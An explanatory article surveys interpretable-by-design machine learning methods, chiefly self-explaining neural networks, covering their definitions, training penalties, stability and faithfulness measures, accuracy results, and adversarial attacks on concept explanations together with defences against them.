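# Self-explaining networks, neural additive models, concept whitening and disentanglement

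## Explanations built into a model and what each kind promises

Self-explaining neural networks, neural additive models, concept whitening and disentanglement are four ways of building an explanation into a machine-learning model during training. A neural network computes its predictions using thousands or billions of learned numbers, and even when the predictions are good, a doctor or a judge cannot tell from those numbers why one case scored high and another low. Researchers usually train the network first and look for an explanation afterwards. These four methods instead restrict the form of the model, or add terms to the training objective, so that some part of the model's computation can serve as the explanation. Each keeps something of linear regression, a model simple enough for a person to analyse by hand.

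### Reading a linear regression

Consider an invented model of flat prices, in thousands of dollars:

price = 50 + 3 × (floor area in m²) + 40 × (bathrooms) − 2 × (minutes' walk to the station)

For a flat of 80 m² with two bathrooms, ten minutes from the station, the model gives 50 + 240 + 80 − 20 = 350. Floor area contributed 240 and the walk took off 20. With one bathroom the prediction would have been 310. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why such a model is readable. The inputs are observed quantities with a clear meaning, such as the number of bathrooms. The sign and size of each coefficient give the direction and strength of that input's contribution. The contributions are added together, so a reader can consider each one separately.

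Even so, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that coefficients lose much of their meaning when inputs are correlated. Suppose every flat in the training data had exactly one bathroom per 40 m². A model with 4 × area and no bathroom term would then make the same predictions on those flats as the one above, and so would a model with 2 × area and 80 × bathrooms. The data cannot distinguish the three models, yet a bathroom adds nothing to the price in one and $80,000 in another. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The sum is still exactly what each of these models computes, but readers can't treat a coefficient as a fact about flats or vaccines.

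### Explaining afterwards and explaining by design

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model whose training did not take the explanation into account. A saliency map marks the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive. Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how much the output changes. Other methods fit a small linear model to the network's behaviour around a single case. Post-hoc methods are convenient because they work on existing models, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that for those models post-hoc explanation may be the only option.

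A model is interpretable by design when its structure or training objective is meant to make its computation readable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts the neural versions into five families, according to whether the explanation consists of input attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. A concept here is a property a person can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "has a bed".

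The two approaches differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods assume structure that ordinary training never creates. If a network wasn't trained on inputs with blanked-out words, it has to extrapolate when given one, so the measured effect of the missing word may have little to do with the word's usual role. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's hidden values. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

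### Rudin's argument for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are interpretable in the first place. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would equal the black box, she reasons, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation therefore departs from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a person facing a particular case does not know whether it is one of them.

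Even matching the outputs would not be enough, because two models can agree while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica gathered the COMPAS records, one of two data sets that recur in this literature. They contain the age, sex, race, prior offences, COMPAS scores and later arrests of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that does not. She objects that ProPublica's model could not settle whether COMPAS uses race, though she does not claim to know that it doesn't.

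She also denies that accuracy requires opacity. On the Broward data, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three priors,

and no arrest for everybody else. Its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. The length of that form is a hazard in itself: if clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. Rudin's other evidence comes from a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came when the researchers could read their models, notice faults in the data and correct them.

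Rudin argues that simple, accurate models often exist because of the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that come close to the best accuracy on a given data set. Finite data usually allow many such models, and a large and varied collection probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about typical data. Her support for it is strongest for tables whose columns are already meaningful. In image recognition, she cites networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and are about as accurate as the networks they came from.

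Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, sets a stricter rule, under which deployers must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy before they use a black box. Proving that no such model exists is far harder than failing to find one, and the survey expects that black boxes would rarely pass. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds instead that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues for the view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin answers that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a black box. The disagreement is empirical, and the answer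 may well be different for predictions made from criminal records than for those made from genomes.

### Whether structure is enough

Rudin says "interpretable" has no all-purpose definition. She uses it for models whose form is constrained to be useful to someone or to respect what is known about the domain. But constraining a model's form does not guarantee that a reader will understand it.

Before most of the methods discussed here existed, Lipton distinguished simulatability from decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with ten thousand coefficients is not simulatable. One with five coefficients on heavily engineered inputs can be simulatable but not decomposable. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision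 trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions with less computation. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, linear models and trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks by this definition. This formal result supports the common intuition about model classes, but it measures the computer's work in answering a question, while Lipton's objection was about the person who reads the answer.

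In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test how people use interpretable models. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in every condition for nearly all the flats. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its coefficients, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

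Participants then priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Those who could see this coefficient corrected the error less than those who could not. A second experiment with prices scaled down to US norms gave the same result. The likely cause is information overload, because the difference essentially disappeared in the last experiment, when a note pointed out that the flat was unusual. The participants were laypeople pricing flats, so the result may not apply to an engineer with time to audit a model. It does show that people can make worse judgments with a perfectly faithful explanation than without one.

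Madsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has causal faithfulness if its scores correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the variables it names. It has semantic faithfulness if the human description of each variable is accurate and the named variables account for enough of the prediction. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender. Its numerical contribution to the output can be exactly right even though the label is incomplete, a fault known as concept leakage. Models that are interpretable by design tend to achieve causal faithfulness more easily than semantic faithfulness, but even causal faithfulness needs checking. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that attention weights, which govern how a network mixes information from different parts of its input, were once accepted as a built-in explanation,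 until a series of studies disputed their faithfulness.

### The four promises

Self-explaining networks are meant to behave, near any given input, like a linear regression on concepts. The prediction is a sum θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in input x, and a neural network computes the weight θᵢ(x) for each input. The formula alone does not ensure that the weights act as regression coefficients. For example, if the only concept is the input itself and θ(x) = x, the model computes x². At x = 3 the weight is 3, so a reader would expect an increase of 0.1 in x to add 0.3, but the output rises from 9 to 9.61, about twice as much. Training has to discourage such gaps and may not fully succeed. Even if the weights are reliable, concepts that the network learned itself may match nothing a person would recognise.

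An additive model guarantees an exact curve for each input, called a shape function, which replaces the input's coefficient and shows its contribution at every value. The model computes its prediction from the sum of these contributions, so plots of the curves describe it completely. They don't necessarily show each input's effect in the world, because a model can divide credit between correlated inputs in different ways, as it did with floor area and bathrooms. Separate curves also cannot represent interactions, such as two drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

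The remaining two promises concern what happens inside a network. A hidden layer with 512 units turns each image into 512 numbers, the coordinates of a point in the layer's 512-dimensional latent space. Each coordinate is a latent axis. Images that the network treats alike tend to lie close together, but ordinary training doesn't require any single axis to have a meaning, and information about stripes, for example, may be spread over hundreds of units. Directions can also be misleading. If two groups of images are centred on (10, 11) and (11, 10), the directions from the origin to the two centres are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Subtracting the midpoint from both centres makes them point in exactly opposite directions.

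Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, promise one latent axis per named concept. Their method whitens the latent space (decorrelates and rescales it), then rotates it so that example images of "airplane" score high on the airplane axis. The claim fails if the axis responds to something else that airplane pictures share, or if later layers get their information about airplanes from other axes. Chen and colleagues say the method gives some insight into what a network is doing, but not a full understanding of it.

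An axis that is uncorrelated with its neighbours can still carry information about them. Two variables are uncorrelated when neither has a linear trend in the other. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The mean of X is 0, and the mean of XY = X³ is also 0, so the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is zero. The same holds for any X distributed symmetrically around zero, provided the averages exist. Yet X determines Y completely. A linear method would find no connection between the two, but the next layers of a neural network are nonlinear and could compute Y from X.

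Disentanglement promises one latent variable for each factor of variation, an underlying property that differs across the data, such as an object's position, size or colour. Its best-known methods build on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random latent variables and reconstructs it from them. Concept whitening relies on labelled examples, whereas these methods typically have none and try to separate the factors through the training objective. The promise fails if one variable mixes size with colour, or if size is spread over several variables. It can also fail less visibly, when a different set of variables would describe the data equally well and nothing in the training favours the set a person would choose.

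### Three meanings of scale

Whether any of these promises holds at scale depends on what has grown. The number of inputs or concepts may grow while everything else stays modest. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, plus or minus two. In the experiments on apartment prices, participants who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than those in any other condition. A longer list also makes it more likely that correlated inputs will share credit.

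The data may instead become richer. A column in a table has a name, but a single pixel or fragment of a word means little, so explanations of images and text need other units. The other recurring data set, MNIST, consists of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each has 784 pixels, already too many for a list of coefficients to be useful to a reader, but the images are centred and contain only one digit. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about photographs or text, where the concepts are more numerous and harder to define.

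Finally, the model itself may get larger. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder that the concepts do not explain. They report average benchmark results within about 10% of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and they found that their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. These are the company's own results on measures it chose, but they count against the assumption that built-in explanation must become a greater handicap as models grow. No one can take in a sum over 33,000 concepts, so a user will see only the largest few terms and has to trust that their labels are right and that the rest can be left out. Madsen and colleagues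 accordingly limit their claim to answering particular questions about an output, and do not say that a person could understand the whole model.

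## Self-explaining neural networks on digits and recidivism records

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built the self-explaining network up from linear regression in stages, asking at each stage what a reader needs to still interpret the coefficients as they would in a linear regression. They tested the design on MNIST, the COMPAS records, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and several tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data sets.

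### Coefficients that depend on the input

In the first stage a neural network chooses the regression's coefficients afresh for every input. Leaving out the constant, the model becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

This model can represent almost anything a deep network can, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that it is no easier to interpret than one. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, agrees. For example, suppose the model has learned to multiply two inputs. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 the output is 6, which the model can compute as 3 × 2 + 0 × 3 or as 0 × 2 + 2 × 3. The first version gives all the credit to x₁ and the second to x₂, even though both can make the same predictions everywhere. The weights become informative only if training ties them to how the output changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want each weight to act as a slope, so that near a given input, a small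 increase in xᵢ changes the output by θᵢ times that increase. They also want neighbouring inputs to have almost the same weights.

The second stage replaces the raw inputs with k concepts, which gives f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x). A concept can be a sum of several inputs, an expert-designed feature, the distance from x to a stored example, or something the network learns. In classification, each class has its own set of weights. With five concepts and ten digits there are fifty weights, and the reader looks at the five for the predicted digit.

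The last stage can combine the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) with a more general function g, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola always used the plain sum in their experiments.

### Five conditions

Their definition calls a model self-explaining if it has the form g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)) and meets five conditions:

1. g is monotone and additively separable, so one concept's contribution does not alter the effect of another's.
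2. g never falls when one of the products rises.
3. θ is "locally difference bounded" by h.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
5. k is small.

The explanation of a prediction is then the list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)).

The third condition has a precise meaning. Around every input x₀ there must be a neighbourhood and a number L such that, for every x in the neighbourhood,

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

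where the bars denote the length of a vector. In words, the weights may change at most L times as fast as the concepts do. The definition measures distance in concepts because the model is supposed to be linear in concepts, and two images can differ in many pixels while containing the same strokes. L may vary from place to place. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered one L for all inputs and thought it too restrictive for real data, which tend to occupy irregular regions of the input space.

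A self-explaining neural network multiplies each concept's value by a relevance score and combines the products into a prediction. Combining them with a plain sum automatically meets two of the definition's five conditions, that the products contribute separately and that the output rises with each one. The designer meets a third condition, a small number of concepts, by choosing that number, k. Training encourages the relevance scores to stay stable across similar inputs, but doesn't guarantee it. No formula enforces the remaining condition, that the concepts be interpretable, because it depends on what people can recognise.

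### Where the concepts come from

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would ideally take concepts from experts, such as the ruggedness, irregularity and elongation of tissue that doctors already consider when looking for tumours. When expert concepts aren't available, the network has to learn its own. They want learned concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input (fidelity). A few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe any one input (diversity), and a person should understand each concept immediately (grounding).

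For fidelity they train h as an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image into k numbers, the concepts, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. A sparsity term serves diversity by pushing most of the k numbers towards zero for any given image. All the parts train together on the loss

L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h

in which L_y penalises wrong predictions, L_θ penalises weights that do not behave as slopes, and L_h penalises poor reconstruction. The constants λ and ξ set how much the last two count.

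This loss doesn't assign meanings to the concepts, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpret each one by displaying the few examples on which its hᵢ is largest. In an MNIST model with a few concepts, the third appeared to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and it strongly supported the predicted class for both of the digits they show. The top examples for the fourth were mostly stylised 2s, and it supported one of the two predictions and opposed the other. On CIFAR-10 the concepts corresponded to conspicuous colours and patterns, such as stripes. The model misclassified one photograph of a deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error.

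Four graduate students who rebuilt the framework from scratch were less impressed. One of them writes in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that examples with sensible explanations were hard to find and did not represent the rest. He also argues that a single concept can mix the thickness of a stroke with its roundness, even though sparsity limits how many concepts are active at once. He adds that the images that activate a concept most show only one end of its scale, and those that activate it least could suggest a different meaning. The students acknowledge that judging an explanation is partly a matter of taste, but other researchers have since used more objective tests to criticize the concept encoder.

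Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set h(x) = x for the COMPAS and UCI tables because the columns already have names. All their evidence about learned concepts therefore comes from images, and the results on tables concern only the weights.

### The penalty on the weights

L_θ compares two quantities at each training input. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each raw input. The Jacobian J_h(x) is a table of how fast each concept changes with each raw input. If the weights were constants, then a small change in one pixel would change the concepts, the weights would turn that into a change in the output, and the gradient would equal θᵀJ_h exactly. The penalty is the size of the discrepancy:

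L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

The product rule shows where the discrepancy comes from. Differentiating the sum of the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) with respect to input xⱼ gives

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ(x) ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ

The first sum is the j-th entry of θᵀJ_h. Subtracting it leaves the second, so

L_θ = ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖

where J_θ is the table of how fast each weight changes with each raw input. The penalty thus measures the movement in the output that comes from changes in the weights, which a reader who takes the weights as fixed will miss.

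The earlier model computes x² with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x. At x = 3, its penalty is the true slope minus the stated weight, 6 − 3 = 3. The second formula gives the same result, since the concept is 3, the weight changes at rate 1, and their product is 3. With a single concept, θ must equal f/h, so training can lower the penalty only by making the network compute something other than x².

With several concepts, the weights can change a lot without raising the penalty. For each pixel, hᵀJ_θ adds up the changes in all k weights, each multiplied by its concept's value, so the changes can cancel even when all of them are large. For example, a model with two inputs and h(x) = x can compute the distance from the origin, f(x) = ‖x‖, using the weights θ(x) = x/‖x‖. The contributions add up correctly, since x₁²/‖x‖ + x₂²/‖x‖ = ‖x‖. The gradient of the distance is also x/‖x‖, so the weights equal the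 slopes and the penalty is zero everywhere except the origin, where the gradient does not exist.

The weights are (1, 0) at the input (0.01, 0) and (−1, 0) at (−0.01, 0), so the explanation reverses over a distance of 0.02. Closer pairs on opposite sides of the origin show the same reversal over smaller distances, so no L can satisfy the third condition at the origin, whatever weights one assigns to it. A training set could still contain many points near the origin and produce an average penalty of zero. The origin can also be central to the data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescale the UCI columns to have mean zero, which puts the average case at the origin.

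A smoother function would avoid the reversal, but it could not keep the penalty at zero. When h(x) = x, a penalty of zero everywhere requires the output to be proportional to distance along every straight line from the origin, and the only such functions that are smooth at the origin are linear regressions. A smooth network that computes anything nonlinear must therefore incur some penalty, and λ controls how much.

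### Removing a concept

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove one concept at a time by setting its weight to zero and record how far the probability of the predicted class drops. They then correlate these drops with the relevance scores in the explanation. They report that on UCI tables, their self-explaining network scores higher than LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a linear model around one case, and SHAP, a related method that divides the prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory.

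Removing a concept is cleaner here than in an ordinary image network, where the tester has to paint over pixels in black or an average colour. But the additive form almost guarantees a good result. Setting θᵢ to zero lowers the class score by exactly θᵢhᵢ, however poorly θᵢ approximates the slope. In the model of x², for example, the contribution at x = 3 is 3 × 3 = 9, and removing the concept lowers the output by 9, even though the weight is half the true slope. The test also keeps the other weights fixed, whereas a real change to the input would make the network recompute them all.

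The test's result also depends on which number is used as the score. On their poster, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write the test as a correlation between the drop and θᵢ alone. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* argues for the product θᵢhᵢ, because a positive weight on a negative concept lowers the output. In the distance model at x = (3, −4), the output is 5 and the weights are 0.6 and −0.8. The contributions are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and −0.8 × −4 = 3.2. Removing the second input causes the larger drop even though its weight is negative, so ranking the inputs by θ alone would reverse their order.

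### The worst-case stability ratio

Stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, must be measured separately. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give two reasons for wanting it in a companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. An explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it, and a reader can use a simplified model in place of the real one only where the simplified model doesn't keep changing. Their example is a pair of photographs of a bull mastiff that look the same. An image network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, yet the saliency maps were remarkably different.

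Their measure looks for the worst neighbour. For an input x it searches all x′ within a distance ε for the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

For post-hoc methods, the explanation replaces θ and the raw input replaces h. COMPAS features are mostly categorical, so arbitrarily small changes are meaningless, and the search covers only other people in the test data.

The ratio can reveal unstable weights even when the penalty is zero. In the distance model, the points (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) give a ratio of 2/0.02 = 100, although the penalty is zero at both. The ratio can also look harmless when the weights are wrong. In the model of x², it is exactly 1 everywhere, but every weight is half the true slope. A developer who wants weights that are both correct and steady has to check the two properties separately.

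Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their network was consistently and substantially more stable than every post-hoc method they tried. In one example on the poster, a 7 is still clearly recognisable after random noise is added. The relative change in the explanation was 0.01 for the self-explaining network, between 0.91 and 1.66 for five other methods, and 6.23 for LIME. In another example, from COMPAS, two people differed only in whether the record listed them as African American. The model trained with the penalty produced more consistent explanations for them than the model trained without it.

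The search for nearby inputs that most change the explanation was more thorough for the self-explaining network than for the other methods. Its weights are differentiable, so the search could follow gradients towards the worst case. For the others, an optimiser estimated the worst case from at most 200 evaluations, and only 40 for LIME. A weaker search tends to understate instability, so the self-explaining network's greater stability is unlikely to be an artefact of the search.

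The units are more of a problem. Multiplying every learned concept by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves the predictions and the training penalty unchanged, but cuts the stability ratio by a factor of 100. The decoder can undo this rescaling, so only the sparsity term, which favours small concept values, penalizes it. On MNIST, a ratio between weights and learned concepts is therefore hard to compare with a ratio between saliency maps and pixels. The results on tabular data are better evidence because h(x) = x fixes the scale. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say in the companion paper that no single value of the ratio is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods.

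Later work doesn't always use this name for the same measure. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the encoder, the weight network and the three-part loss, but puts the model's output f in the numerator of the ratio, where the original has θ. By that definition, a linear regression with large coefficients counts as unstable, although its coefficients never change.

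Stability is also weak evidence that an explanation is right, since a method that returned the same explanation for every input would score perfectly. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, models simple enough that the correct explanation can be calculated. LIME was the least stable of the three and also the most accurate.

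Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola question whether an explanation should always be stable. If an image classifier relies on background noise, and does so differently from one picture to the next, an explanation that leaves out the noise will be stable but will omit part of what the model does. They suggest that someone debugging the model needs the noise included, while someone who hopes to learn about the world from it needs the stable part. A self-explaining network avoids some of this conflict because the model uses the weights that form its explanation, so a penalty that makes those weights steadier also changes the model.

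### Accuracy, and a rival penalty

Constraining the function too much can reduce accuracy. On MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola obtained 99.11% with λ = 0, slightly above typical results for LeNet, the standard small network on which they based theirs. At λ = 1, the strongest penalty they used, accuracy fell to 98.7%, and errors rose from 89 to 130 per 10,000 digits. The model whose concepts they display reached 99.03%. On some other data sets, a moderate penalty improved accuracy, probably because it discouraged overfitting.

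On COMPAS, the self-explaining network reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression. This shows that weights that adapt to the input can beat fixed ones, but not that the design matches an unconstrained network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed both figures after dropping records whose label differed from that of at least 80% of otherwise identical records. They describe the label as the COMPAS risk score, so 82.02% would be the rate at which the network reproduces a company's score. It wouldn't be comparable with results on predicting arrests, such as those for the three-rule CORELS model.

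The original paper reports 78.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and describes this as on par with regularised networks of the same size. The students' version matched the published accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS fairly closely, but its accuracy fell significantly more as the penalty grew. The students also caution that both data sets are too easy to show whether the design can compete with the best ordinary networks.

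Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), who developed a competing method called ExpO, report a lower accuracy on MNIST in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. They write that the structure of a self-explaining network reduces its accuracy to roughly 97%, while an ordinary network and one trained with ExpO both reach 99%. An accuracy of 97% means about 300 errors per 10,000 digits, more than twice as many as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found at their strongest penalty. Plumb and colleagues do not give the settings they used. Differences in code may account for some of the gap, since the students thought the public implementation of the framework contained a major bug and so rebuilt it from the paper. Two teams got close to 99% with self-explaining networks, so a drop to 97% seems possible with this design but not typical.

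ExpO puts no restriction on the form of the network. During training it samples points around an input, fits a linear model to the network's predictions at those points, and penalises the squared error of the fit. A post-hoc method such as LIME then explains the finished network. Plumb and colleagues object to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola relying on gradients, because a gradient describes a function only very close to one point. Where the function has small wiggles, the gradients at two neighbouring points can be completely different, while a line fitted across the neighbourhood still follows the general trend.

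A longer version of the paper, by Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), also titled *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, leaves out the 97% figure and instead compares the two designs on the UCI breast cancer data. The main measure is the mean squared error of a linear explanation over a small neighbourhood, so lower is better. The explanations came from MAPLE, a post-hoc method that learns from the data which cases count as neighbours. An ExpO model tuned for accuracy made far fewer mistakes than the self-explaining network but was harder to explain, with an explanation error of 0.039 against 0.014. When Plumb and colleagues strengthened the ExpO penalty until the two models were about equally accurate, ExpO's explanation error fell to 0.0014, a tenth of the self-explaining network's.

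That comparison leaves out the explanation that the self-explaining network was built to give. The network's own weights were more faithful, with an error of 0.000031, about a hundred times lower than LIME's 0.0035 on the heavily penalised ExpO model. They were also less stable. The average squared change in the explanation between neighbouring points was 0.0021 for the self-explaining network and 0.000024 for LIME on the ExpO model. Each design is well ahead on one measure and well behind on the other, although Plumb and colleagues call the two sets of numbers "generally comparable". These results come from a table with named columns, where no concepts had to be learned.

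Plumb and colleagues also tested whether such measures matter to people. They asked 60 online participants to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, guided by LIME's explanations, and analysed 54 of them after excluding those who had probably clicked at random. Participants needed 8.00 changes on average with an ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary network. Most of those who preferred the ExpO model said the price moved as the explanation had led them to expect. The study did not include a self-explaining network. It also hid the feature names, so it tested how well people can act on a list of slopes, not whether they understand the concepts the slopes belong to.

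## Attacks on the concepts of self-explaining networks, and later versions

An explanation from a self-explaining network consists of concept values h(x) and weights θ(x), but training stabilizes only the weights. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) showed that small changes to an image can rearrange the concept values without changing the predicted class. Later researchers defended concepts against such attacks, or adapted the design to time series, larger images or text.

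### A 9 with the concepts of a 2

Zheng and colleagues used Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own code to train a network with 12 concepts on MNIST. They took an image x of a 9 and a target image xₜ of a 2, then searched for an altered image x* that minimises

‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λL_y(f(x*), y)

The first term pulls the concept values towards those of the 2. The second discourages any change in the prediction, since y is the label 9. No pixel could change by more than 0.3.

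The network still labelled the altered image a 9, but its concept values were now close to those of the 2. A change of 0.3 can be visible if pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, though Zheng and colleagues describe the two 9s as visually close. The weights hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as they would to a real 2, and could not explain why they didn't.

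The stability condition does not prevent this attack because it only stops the weights from changing more than L times as fast as the concepts. Nothing limits how fast h itself changes, and a large jump in h makes the condition easier to satisfy. If an attack moves the concept values by 5 and the weights by 0.1, the stability ratio is 0.02, which indicates high stability. The training penalty does not prevent the attack either, because the penalty is zero wherever the weights are locally constant, however fast h changes.

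An attack can change the explanation without changing the prediction because many sets of concept values give the same sum. For example, if two concepts both have weight 1, the values (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give a score of 3, but the score comes entirely from the first concept in one case and entirely from the second in the other. This weakness is specific to learned concepts. When h(x) = x, as it can be for tabular datasets such as COMPAS, a small change in the inputs is an equally small change in the concepts.

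Zheng and colleagues measured distances between concept values across the whole test set to see whether the single example was typical. Before any attack, an image was much closer to its nearest neighbour of the same digit than to its nearest neighbour of a different digit. After the attack, it was closer to an image of a different digit than it had originally been to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. If anything, this comparison understates the attack, because the attacker tried only 100 random target images, whereas the natural distances are minimums over all pairs.

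They also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that compares an image with 15 learned prototypes, which people can view as pictures of digits. Its concept values are the distances to these prototypes. Its weights are the same for every input, so its stability ratio is exactly zero everywhere, the best possible score.

An unaltered image of a 2 was 0.23 and 0.34 away from the two prototypes of a 2, closer than to any other prototype. After the attack, those distances were 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94. The network still predicted a 2, so its explanation would be that the image is a 2 because it most resembles a 0. Across the test set, the attack made images about as far from the correct digit's prototypes as from those of the nearest wrong digit.

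Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies but left them to future work. One is to train the network on attacked images (adversarial training). The other is to limit how fast the concepts can change with the input, ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ M ‖x − x₀‖. Combined with the original condition, this would keep the weights from changing more than LM times as fast as the input. M cannot be too small, because one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, and the concepts have to reflect that change.

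### Training against the attacks

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training on concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict concepts that people have labelled, then predict the class from the concept values alone. The labels make the damage from an attack easier to judge, because an altered concept value can be plainly false. Sinha and colleagues expect their attacks to work on any concept-based model, but they did not test a self-explaining network.

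The data sets were MNIST digits with 12 added concepts, photographs of 200 kinds of bird with 112 concepts such as wing colour, and knee X-rays with 10 medical concepts. An erasure attack removes a concept that the model had found in the image. An introduction attack adds concepts that the model had not found, and a confounding attack does both. All three attacks must leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, the value for bone spurs rises sharply while the overall grade of arthritis stays the same, which could lead a doctor to treat a problem that doesn't exist.

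The defence alternates between two steps. It first alters each training image, within a small limit, to make the predicted concepts as wrong as possible. It then updates the network to predict the right concepts from both the altered image and the original. The table compares models that learned concepts and classes together, with and without this defence.

| | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
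| Successful erasures, no defence | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Successful erasures, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Prediction error, no defence | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Prediction error, with defence | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The prediction error is the root mean square error of the arthritis grade for knees, and the share of wrong answers for digits and birds. The defended model misclassified 27% of birds, compared with 19% without the defence, though Sinha and colleagues call the errors with and without it similar. The defended model also got 19% of the birds' concepts wrong, compared with 13%.

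A version that trained the concepts alone for the first half of the epochs cut successful erasures further, to 18%, 23% (for the targeted bird concepts) and 1%. The defence also weakened confounding attacks, raising the overlap between the bird concepts before and after an attack from 0.20 to about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. These numbers measure resistance to particular attacks, so a better search might succeed more often.

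### Time series with measured concepts

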